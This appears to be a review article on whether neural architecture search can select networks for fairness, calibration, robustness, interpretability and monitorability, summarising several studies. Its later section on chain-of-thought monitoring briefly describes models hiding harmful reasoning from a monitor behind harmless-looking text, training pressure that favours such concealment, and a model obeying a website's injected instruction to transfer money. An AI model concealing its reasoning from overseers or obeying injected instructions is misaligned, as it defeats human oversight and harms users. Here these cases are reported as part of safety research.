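$$\left|\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x \in M}\text{Rank}(x) - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W}\text{Rank}(x)\right|$$

If men's photographs have an average rank of 1 and women's an average rank of 3, the disparity is 2.

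Dooley and colleagues first trained 29 existing architectures on the face datasets CelebA and VGGFace2, with men and women balanced. They varied the loss, optimiser and learning rate across 355 training runs. Among the networks with less than 30% error, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Selecting for accuracy alone therefore does not reliably produce a fair network.

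They then built a search space around the Dual Path Network (DPN), the hand-designed architecture with the lowest error. The DPN's repeating block has three operations, and the search could choose each from nine kinds of convolution, which gives 729 designs. The search also chose the optimiser, the learning rate and one of three standard face-recognition losses. It selected for low error and low rank disparity.

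The search method was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to train next. None of the three losses is designed to improve fairness, so this is the second arrangement, which combines a special fitness measure with ordinary training. However, the winner has its own loss and learning rate as well as its own architecture, so the study doesn't isolate the architecture's contribution.

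### The result against bias-reducing methods

Dooley and colleagues compared the winner with three hand-designed networks, with and without three bias-reducing methods. The first randomly changes some training labels for the group that the network recognises better. The second changes the training loss to require a wider separation between faces in the disadvantaged group. The third trains an extra network to remove information about gender from the features. Each cell below gives the error in per cent, then the rank disparity, for networks trained on VGGFace2.

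| Added method | Searched design | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66; 0.23 | 3.56; 0.27 | 4.09; 0.27 | 5.47; 0.38 |
| Changed labels | 4.95; 0.18 | 5.87; 0.32 | 5.73; 0.45 | 5.75; 0.44 |
| Wider separation | 4.14; 0.25 | 6.06; 0.36 | 5.47; 0.26 | 5.23; 0.25 |
| Information removal | 6.20; 0.41 | 4.76; 0.34 | 4.75; 0.25 | 5.03; 0.30 |

Without an added bias-reducing method, the searched design is fairer and more accurate than all nine combinations of a hand-designed network and such a method. This is the best evidence in the fairness literature that selection can replace a specialised objective. The lead in fairness is small, at 0.23 against 0.25 for the next-best combinations, but the lead in accuracy is clearer, at over one percentage point.

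The bias-reducing methods were also weak baselines. They increased the disparity they were supposed to reduce in five of the nine combinations, and increased the error in seven.

The paper's other measures are enough to calculate the error for each gender. For the searched design, accuracy on men and women differs by 3.0 percentage points, and the error ratio, |1 − E_men/E_women|, is 0.582. If the test set has equal numbers of men and women, the error is about 5.2% for women and 2.2% for men, which averages to the reported total. The same calculation for the DPN gives about 5.9% and 2.1%. The search therefore seems to have reduced the error for women by about 0.7 points, but it is still more than twice the error for men.

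(The DPN calculation uses an error of 3.98%, which the paper gives in some places instead of 3.56%. The higher figure fits the other measures better. It also matters for the claim that the searched design beats the DPN on accuracy as well as fairness, which is false if 3.56% is right.)

The CelebA results look more impressive but are harder to trust. The best searched network had 3.22% error and a disparity of 1.96, compared with 11.30% and 4.6 for the ArcFace baseline, but elsewhere in the paper ArcFace's error on CelebA is 4.35%. Dooley and colleagues also highlight a disparity of just 0.03, which one searched design reached with the label-changing method added. Under the same method, a second searched design had a disparity of 5.46 and 12.27% error, though its block differs only in whether a normalisation step comes before or after one convolution. The 0.03 could easily be luck, given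 how much the results vary between such similar designs.

### Evolution did worse in the one direct comparison

Dooley and colleagues also tried NSGA-II, an evolutionary method that optimises several objectives at once, and MO-ASHA, which stops weak candidates early. The table shows the design each method found on VGGFace2.

| Search | Accuracy | Rank disparity | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 96.3% | 0.23 | 0.58 |
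| MO-ASHA | 95.2% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| NSGA-II (evolution) | 86.8% | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The evolved design is much less accurate and has the largest rank disparity. One design per method isn't enough to show that evolution is generally worse at finding fair networks, but the strongest fairness result doesn't depend on evolution.

The evolved design is, however, the fairest of the three by the error ratio. The same calculation as before gives it an error of about 17.5% for women and 8.9% for men. Its error for women is over three times that of the Bayesian winner, and it looks fairer only because its error for men is also much higher. A search that used this ratio as its only fairness score could have selected it. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023), a set of guidelines for automated machine learning, advises developers to allow for the limits of fairness metrics and to state their assumptions.

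Evolution can also target fairness without architecture search. The method in *Fairness-aware Multiobjective Evolutionary Learning* (2024) evolves a population of networks with the same architecture. In each generation, it chooses a representative subset of the available fairness measures and uses them to select networks.

### Transfer to other faces

The searched networks did well on face datasets they had not trained on. On LFW, a set of web photographs, the VGGFace2 winner reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the best DPN. On AgeDB, it reached 80.0%, compared with 71.9%.

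The gains in fairness also carried over to attributes that were not used in the search. Dooley and colleagues tested race on the RFW dataset and found that no hand-designed network beat the searched ones on accuracy and fairness together, whichever of the five fairness measures they used. On AgeDB, they compared accuracy across four age groups. The largest gap for the VGGFace2 winner was 18.8 points, which is still very large but smaller than the gaps of 21.1 to 28.9 points for three hand-designed networks.

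One possible reason is that the searched network's features contain less information about gender. A small classifier predicted gender with 70% accuracy from that network's last layer, and with 86% to 91% from the last layers of three DPNs.

All these tests used the weights from the original training. They show that the trained networks generalise, but not that the architecture would still be fair if someone trained it on different faces.

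Search may not improve fairness on every dataset. *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and four loss functions on the simpler task of predicting gender from a face. The same model could be biased in opposite directions on different datasets, even when each dataset had equal numbers of men and women. Most studies find lower accuracy on women, but in this one a small convolutional network was less accurate on men in two celebrity datasets. A search that scores fairness on a single dataset may therefore select a network that is biased in the opposite direction on another.

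Jaiswal and colleagues support the broader claim that architecture matters. Adding skip connections to the small network raised its accuracy on women and lowered it on men. More complex models had smaller disparities and depended less on the choice of loss, but they had also trained on more data, which could explain these differences.

Later work, such as *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), also cites Dooley and colleagues as evidence that bias depends on architecture. That paper, which concerns systems that detect fake faces held up to a camera, cautions that vision transformers are not automatically fairer than convolutional networks.

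### Separating design, loss and data on skin images

Medical imaging offers a more direct comparison between architecture and training. In *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise five skin diseases. Their unfairness score adds the gap between light-skin and overall accuracy to the gap between dark-skin and overall accuracy. For example, a network with 81.90% accuracy on light skin, 59.26% on dark skin and 81.69% overall scores 0.0021 + 0.2243 = 0.2264.

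The experiments started from MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, and changed the loss, the balance of the training data and the architecture in different combinations. The fairness-aware loss gives more weight to errors on the smaller group. The search used reinforcement learning rather than evolution.

| What changed | Accuracy | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.05% | 0.2325 |
| Loss | 81.34% | 0.2105 |
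| Loss and data balance | 82.14% | 0.1528 |
| Architecture, selected partly for fairness | 84.06% | 0.1755 |
| Loss, data balance and architecture | 84.24% | 0.1514 |

The fourth row belongs to the second arrangement. Its architecture reduced unfairness more than twice as much as the specialised loss did, but less than the loss and data balancing together. Adding the architecture change to those two raised accuracy by two points and barely affected fairness. The last row, which combines special fitness with special training, belongs to the third arrangement.

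These figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives two different scores for MobileNetV2 with the fairness-aware loss and balanced data, 0.1528 in this table and 0.2264 in another. If the higher score is right, architecture contributed much more to the final result.

*The Larger The Fairer?* (2022), an earlier study of small networks, also suggests that data affects fairness. Its compact design lowered the unfairness score from MobileNetV2's 0.2325 to 0.1973, and data balancing then lowered it to 0.1365. Because the study appeared some months before the first version of the paper by Dooley and colleagues, it casts doubt on their claim to have run the first architecture search for fairness.

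Sheng and colleagues also ran a search that put more weight on fairness, and the resulting design halved the unfairness score to 0.0779. Compared with the accuracy-oriented design, accuracy on dark skin rose from 69.23% to 71.79%, while accuracy on light skin fell from 84.37% to 79.58%. About two thirds of the reduction in the gap came from lower accuracy on light skin. The gain on dark skin is uncertain because it is about as large as the standard deviation between trained models. The overall accuracies imply that only about 1% of the test images show dark skin, so a few images could shift the score noticeably.

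### Does accuracy-only search produce fair models?

The first arrangement, where reliability is a by-product of selecting for accuracy, did poorly in a study of tabular data. In *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, Das and Dooley (2023) searched for models that predict income or reoffending from a person's records. They measured fairness mainly by statistical parity difference, the gap between groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 20% of women, the difference is 0.10.

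Das and Dooley sampled 100 combinations of architecture and training settings from each of three search spaces. Some choices changed the parity difference by as much as 0.40, so a search had wide variation in fairness to select from. They then ran Bayesian optimisation twice, once for accuracy alone and once for accuracy and fairness. The accuracy-only search sometimes found slightly more accurate models, but those models were much less fair. Adding fairness to the selection score reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

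The models found by the search reportedly also beat 12 bias-reducing methods. However, the comparison favours the search because it tuned its models' learning rate, batch size and other settings, while the methods that change training ran with their default settings. A fairer test would give each bias-reducing method the same tuning budget.

One of the three search spaces, consisting of plain fully connected networks, often produced models that made the same prediction for everyone. Such a model has a parity difference of zero because every group gets the favourable prediction equally often. This is the fairness equivalent of the "robustness trap" in the *NERO-Net* search. Das and Dooley left the fully connected search space out of their main experiments.

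### Calibration across a whole search space

Calibration concerns the confidence that a network reports. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a network reports about 95% confidence on 600 images and gets 90% of them right, and reports about 70% on another 400 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%.

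*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured the calibration of 117,702 trained networks, covering 39,234 designs on three image datasets. Of these designs, 6,466 differ in how their layers connect and come from the same search space as the networks Jung and colleagues attacked. The other 32,768 differ in the number of filters in each of five layers. The study used existing networks and ran no search, so it fits none of the three arrangements, but it shows what a search over these designs could find.

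Selecting for accuracy should improve calibration to some extent. Among networks with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were generally better calibrated, but this relationship did not hold across the whole set of connection patterns.

The choice of dataset is a more serious problem. A design's calibration rank on CIFAR-10 was only weakly related to its rank on CIFAR-100, even though Tao and colleagues describe the images as the same. The correlation between ranks on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet was about zero, and it was negative among the 1,000 most accurate designs. Ranks on CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet agreed better. An engineer therefore can't expect a design evolved to be well calibrated on a small, easy dataset to stay well calibrated on a harder one.

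The effect of network size on calibration depended heavily on the dataset. Widening the layers had a modest effect on CIFAR-10 but raised the ECE from 3% to 8% on the reduced ImageNet.

Temperature scaling can also improve calibration without a search, and it takes very little compute. It divides all of a trained network's class scores by one number, fitted on a separate set of images. If one of two classes scores 3 higher than the other, the network's confidence in that class is 95%. Dividing the scores by 2 cuts the difference to 1.5 and the confidence to 82%. The network's accuracy doesn't change because the classes stay in the same order.

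On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between designs' calibration rankings before and after temperature scaling. A search that selected for low ECE straight after training would therefore be of little use to anyone who applies temperature scaling afterwards. Scaling each candidate before scoring it would make more sense and would add very little computation.

Even then, the score would depend on how the researchers measure it. After temperature scaling, the measured ECE roughly doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, and the rankings at these two settings barely agreed. Each bin then contains few images, so chance alone can create a gap between confidence and accuracy.

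Low ECE is also not enough as a fitness measure, because a network that always answers "cat" with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated on ten equally common classes. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by combining accuracy and calibration in a weighted harmonic mean, much like the fitness formula in *NERO-Net*. The 20 designs that scored best on CIFAR-10 all have a skip connection in the same position, but this may not be a useful rule for other data because the rankings transfer poorly.

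Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a network can detect unfamiliar inputs. Tao and colleagues measured how well a network's confidence separates ordinary CIFAR-10 images from noisy ones and from photographs of house numbers. Across networks of varying accuracy, this ability seemed unrelated to ECE. A search for networks that handle changed conditions would have to test for those conditions directly.

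Tao and colleagues found a strong correlation between calibration and resistance to attack among the 1,000 most accurate designs in this search space, while Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation in 326 classifiers. The two findings are compatible, since the designs here share a training recipe and a basic structure, and the 326 classifiers differ in both.

### What "robust" means in a search for driving networks

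Adde, Gianzina and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Evolutionary Multi-Objective Network Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning (EMNAS-RL)*, evolved the convolutional part of a network that steers simulated cars around a three-lane oval track. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to increase a reward that favours smooth driving without collisions.

The search selects for high reward, few weights and little computation. Training also maximises reward, so this is the first arrangement with a preference for small networks added. The ordinary objective already includes safe driving, much as the restoration objective included closeness to the original image.

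To save time, the search ranks candidates after 20 rounds of training instead of the full 300. In one version, each new generation first learns to imitate the best driver of the previous generation, using 12,000 recorded examples of that driver's observations and actions. Adde and colleagues compared this version with the plain search in six settings. Its median reward was higher in five of them, and the middle half of its candidates' rewards spanned a narrower range in all six.

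This consistency is the closest the results come to showing "robustness". Adde and colleagues describe the imitation step as a robust way to carry learning from one generation to the next. They report no tests on a different track, with faulty sensors or under attack, so the word in the title doesn't mean that the evolved network drives reliably when conditions change.

After full training, the best evolved design reached a peak reward of 1,190, about 4% higher than the 1,140 reached by the design set by hand. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs for either figure. Rewards varied a lot during the search. The plain version found a best reward of 622 with four networks over 10 generations, but only 509 in a search several times larger, with 20 networks over 15 generations. With this much variation, a 4% lead in a single comparison could be chance. The study also includes no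 random search, so even a real gain might not be due to evolution.

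## Can architectures be chosen for safety properties?

No loss measures how easily people can understand a network, monitor it for misbehaviour or verify its safety as directly as squared error measures how close a restored image is to the original. One possible approach is to keep the training loss unchanged and select architectures that make these tasks easier. Architecture affects some of these tasks, but the best examples were designed by people rather than found by search, and they also depend on training.

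Selection can only work if four conditions hold:

- The property depends on the architecture, not mainly on the data or the training.
- The search can measure it cheaply, because it has to score hundreds or thousands of candidates.
- A network can't easily score well without having the property. FGSM failed this condition as a measure of resistance to attack.
- The designs that score best in the search stay ahead at a larger size and after further training.

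A certified network can't score well falsely, because its certificate is a proof, but interpretability and monitorability have no such proofs.

### A search for interpretable classifiers

Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, evolved image classifiers for accuracy and for a score they call introspectability. To compute it, they run a trained network on the validation images of one class and average the outputs of every layer, which gives one long list of numbers per class. The score is the average cosine distance between the lists of two classes:

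$$\text{Introspectability} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{c<k} \left(1 - \frac{a_c \cdot a_k}{\lVert a_c\rVert\,\lVert a_k\rVert}\right)$$

Here K is the number of classes and a_c is the list for class c. If the lists for cats and dogs were (4, 3) and (3, 4), their distance would be 0.04, because both classes activate the network in nearly the same way. If they were (5, 0) and (0, 5), the distance would be 1.

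The researchers searched the NASBench-201 space and trained the candidate networks with ordinary cross-entropy. They also tried introspectability as an extra training loss, so the study compares architecture selection with training on a specialised objective. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Best introspectability | Median introspectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
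| Search for accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| Search for both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| Introspectability as a loss | 85.9% | 72.8% | 0.331 | 0.178 |
| Search for both, then the loss | 87.7% | 74.2% | 0.654 | 0.249 |

Selecting architectures gave higher introspectability here than training with the specialised loss, but the comparison is uneven because the loss slowed training by several orders of magnitude, so the researchers could try fewer designs with it. Applying the loss to the best designs from the search gave the highest introspectability, so the loss was still useful after selection.

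The best accuracy and the best introspectability in a table row can come from different designs. Carmichael and colleagues found a clear trade-off between accuracy and introspectability, which got worse on harder datasets. On ImageNet16-120, searching for both raised the best introspectability only from 0.301 to 0.317, while median accuracy fell by almost six points.

The introspectability score takes little compute to calculate and depends on the network's design. Networks with high scores had more pooling layers, which average neighbouring values, and fewer convolutions. It is less clear that the score measures interpretability, because it shows that a network keeps classes apart internally but not how the network reaches its answers.

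There is some evidence that high introspectability is useful in practice. When the researchers mislabelled 20% of the training images, networks with high introspectability helped them find about 20% more of the errors among the most suspicious fifth of the images. However, their error-finding method uses the same kind of distances that the search maximised, which gives these networks an advantage.

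A high introspectability score can also be misleading. Some networks in the study scored high but did no better than guessing. Carmichael and colleagues warn that someone could raise the score by adding blocks that have no effect on the output.

It is unknown whether the ranking holds at a larger scale. The researchers gave their most accurate CIFAR-10 design four times as many filters and trained it for 200 epochs. They report its error, 4.45%, but not its introspectability.

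### Language models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's connections readable by training small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to trace.

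They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections.

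The best evidence that Gao and colleagues understood a circuit is that they could predict its mistakes. One model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. When they tested long lists, the full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

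Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never match the leading dense ones.

The evidence on scale is mixed. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and its interpretability. But the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data also generally made the circuits larger, so an interpretable design may become less interpretable with further training.

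### Is sparsity part of the architecture?

A weight of zero amounts to a missing connection, so the finished models have a sparse architecture. The designers chose only how many connections to keep, and training determined which ones. The network started out dense, and after every step of gradient descent, the program set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. It kept progressively fewer weights over the first half of training.

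The models became more interpretable using only an ordinary cross-entropy loss, but their training also involved repeatedly removing weights, so the result does not show that ordinary training is enough. Parts of the design also helped, such as layers that pass on only the largest quarter of their values.

An evolutionary search could choose a network's width, number of nonzero weights and kinds of layer, but it could hardly choose the individual connections, which it could leave to training. Specifying which million of a billion weights are nonzero takes about 11 million bits, whereas 14 bits are enough to specify one of the 15,625 designs in NASBench-201.

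Researchers could separate the two contributions by keeping the final pattern of connections, resetting the remaining weights to random values and training them in the ordinary way. If the circuits stayed small, the pattern would explain their size.

Sparsity alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a network's circuits smaller. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained vision transformers, then trained them further to recover accuracy. Removing 70% doubled a measure of how cleanly the weights split into separate groups, from 0.27 to 0.54. Yet the circuits for recognising individual classes grew slightly, taking up 15.0% of the nodes (the individual values the network computes) in the unpruned model and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the main pruned models.

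Zhang's models are much less sparse than OpenAI's and do a different task, so the two results don't conflict. But they suggest that when and how training removes weights matters, as well as how many. Zhang also shows how a measure that takes little compute could mislead a search. The circuits in the 90% sparse models contained about a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

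### Small circuits can give a false picture

Gao and colleagues measured circuits by counting connections, which are bound to be fewer in a sparse model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, with a clear difference on two of three language tasks. But he also found that a small circuit may not show what the model really does.

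One test of a method for extracting circuits used a nonsense task. The right next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name, and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. The model had no reason to know this rule, but the method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. An ordinary pronoun task needed about ten nodes. The method can apparently create a behaviour the network didn't have before by freezing the right parts of it.

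Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun in 81% of those cases, so it can't have been relying on this method.

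Drori blames the extraction method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. He also set the unwanted parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values, which may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing a circuit badly damaged the full model's performance, but they acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests.

Examining weights one at a time avoids this problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Sparse training therefore probably makes networks easier to interpret, but circuit size would be a poor fitness measure on its own.

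### Models that reason in readable text

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that such monitoring partly depends on the transformer architecture.

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later words, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. It can get back down only when the model writes a word and reads it again. Suppose a model has 60 layers that can each do one step of reasoning, and a problem needs 600 steps that each depend on the one before. The model has to go through its layers at least ten times, and it can carry results from one pass to the next only in the text.

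Some newer designs feed a model's internal activations back into it instead of written words. Such a model can reason at length without writing anything down, so a monitor can't read its reasoning. The architecture clearly affects a safety property here, and developers don't need a search to discover that. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider whether to go ahead with such a design and, if they deploy it, document the decision.

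The architecture ensures only that some of the reasoning passes through the text, not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues attribute readability to the human writing that models learn from in early training, and warn that later training could erode it. The text may drift away from ordinary language if training rewards only correct answers, or stop reflecting how the model reached its answer if training rewards reasoning that looks good.

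Larger models may also need written reasoning less. In the example above, a model with 120 layers would need only five passes. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more reasoning internally.

Measuring how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored looks practical. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking any capable language model to rate the text's legibility (how easy the reasoning is to follow) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is written out). But a high rating doesn't prove that the text is complete, because a model can write harmless-looking reasoning while the harmful part happens internally.

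Selection could make misbehaviour harder to detect from a model's text. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers may use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks, fix them and train again. Over several rounds, this might favour models whose text doesn't reveal misbehaviour, even if the training loss never depends on that text. A search that selected architectures by their monitorability rating would apply the same pressure more directly.

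### Honesty and staying within instructions

Honesty seems to depend mainly on data and training. A developer can train one copy of a network to give true answers and another to give false ones, even though both have the same architecture. Korbak and colleagues note that nearly all leading AI systems are transformers, so differences in honesty between them probably come more from training than from architecture.

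Architecture search also has a practical problem, because it requires small candidates and short training, and a small, briefly trained language model can barely follow instructions. Most candidates would fail for lack of ability, leaving little honesty or obedience to compare. Accuracy under a strong attack is similarly hard to compare when every candidate scores close to zero.

An architecture chosen for safety could make good behaviour easier to learn. Among other failures, Korbak and colleagues mention a model that follows a website's instruction to transfer money. A standard transformer reads the user's request and the website's text as one sequence. A model that kept them separate might learn more easily which to obey, though it would still need training to do so.

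Design can do more if it includes the software around the network. An agent without access to a payment system can't transfer money, whatever its weights are. Dong and colleagues describe searches that count safety towards the fitness of agent scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and organise its work. This approach seems more promising for keeping a system within limits than for making it honest, because a program can block a payment much more easily than it can detect a lie.

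Neither side has the experimental evidence it needs. Researchers would have to train several architectures of similar ability on the same data and compare how often the resulting models lie or exceed their instructions.

### When the score replaces the goal

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms. In some, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted, and in others, evolution exploited a bug that nobody had noticed.

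Lehman and colleagues give the example of evolving a robot that walks steadily. A natural fitness function is the distance the robot covers before it falls. But a tall robot can cover some distance just by toppling forwards. If the early robots can barely walk, the tall one wins, and the next generation inherits its height instead of a better way of walking.

Architecture searches have similar problems. For example, networks that gave the same answer to every input looked resistant to attack in *NERO-Net* and fair in the search by Das and Dooley.

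Researchers who choose methods by their scores can make the same mistake. Drori switched from using averages for unwanted parts of a network to setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits for the same performance. He later thought the averages might have given a more accurate picture, and concluded that researchers shouldn't only optimise circuit size and performance.

Checks like the one that Valentim and colleagues added for constant answers catch only failures that researchers have already seen or can imagine. A wider search space lets evolution find new designs, but it is also more likely to contain unforeseen failures, in which a network scores well without having the property that the score is meant to measure.

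### How much of the winner's lead is luck?

Even a perfectly valid measure will overrate the winner if it is noisy. Each run of the *NERO-Net* search trained about 400 candidates and scored them on 3,500 images. If a network gets about half of the images right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{3{,}500}} \approx 0.0085$$

or 0.85 percentage points. Suppose that all 400 designs are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The highest of 400 such scores lies on average about 2.97 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore look about 2.5 points better than it is, although there is nothing to choose between the designs.

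This effect grows slowly with the number of designs. The best of ten would look 1.3 points too good, and the best of 1,000, 2.8 points too good. Scoring all candidates on the same images reduces the problem somewhat, because an unusually easy set of images raises every score.

Accuracy also varies randomly between training runs. For the best *NERO-Net* design, accuracy under FGSM had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across runs. Combined with the sampling error, this gives a total standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If 400 designs were equally accurate, the one with the highest score would then appear nearly four points more accurate than it is.

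Designs differ in practice, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.48. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.68, so roughly two thirds of a design's lead should remain when it is retrained. The best of their 214 designs scored 0.53 points above average, so its expected lead after retraining is about 0.36 points.

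### Testing the winner again

The simplest remedy is to score the winner on new data not used in the search. If the researchers test only one design on this data, the choice of images no longer inflates its score. If they test ten finalists and report the best, some of the bias returns. With 10,000 new images and an accuracy of about 50%, the best of ten equally accurate finalists would score about 0.8 percentage points above its true accuracy.

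Testing on new data doesn't help if the measure is wrong. Testing with FGSM on a million extra images would still overrate a network that resists FGSM by gradient masking. The network chosen by the search therefore needs a stronger test than the one used to select it. For resistance to attack, researchers can use many-step and gradient-free attacks. For interpretability, they can use their explanation of the network to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. For monitorability, Korbak and colleagues suggest having a separate team try to get harmful behaviour past the monitor.

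If researchers respond to a failed test by changing the search until the winning architecture passes, the strong test becomes part of the selection. They then need another test to judge the result.

A claim about an architecture also requires retraining it from new random weights, because a good result might come from one set of weights that did well by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Ten more runs add little to a search that has already trained hundreds of candidates, although each final run usually takes longer.

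These checks matter more in systems that keep modifying themselves. Dong and colleagues describe agents that update their own memory, skills and working methods, with each accepted change becoming part of the next version. Researchers running an architecture search can discard a winner that fails its final test, but in a self-modifying system, later changes may already depend on a faulty one, so each change has to be tested before the system accepts it.
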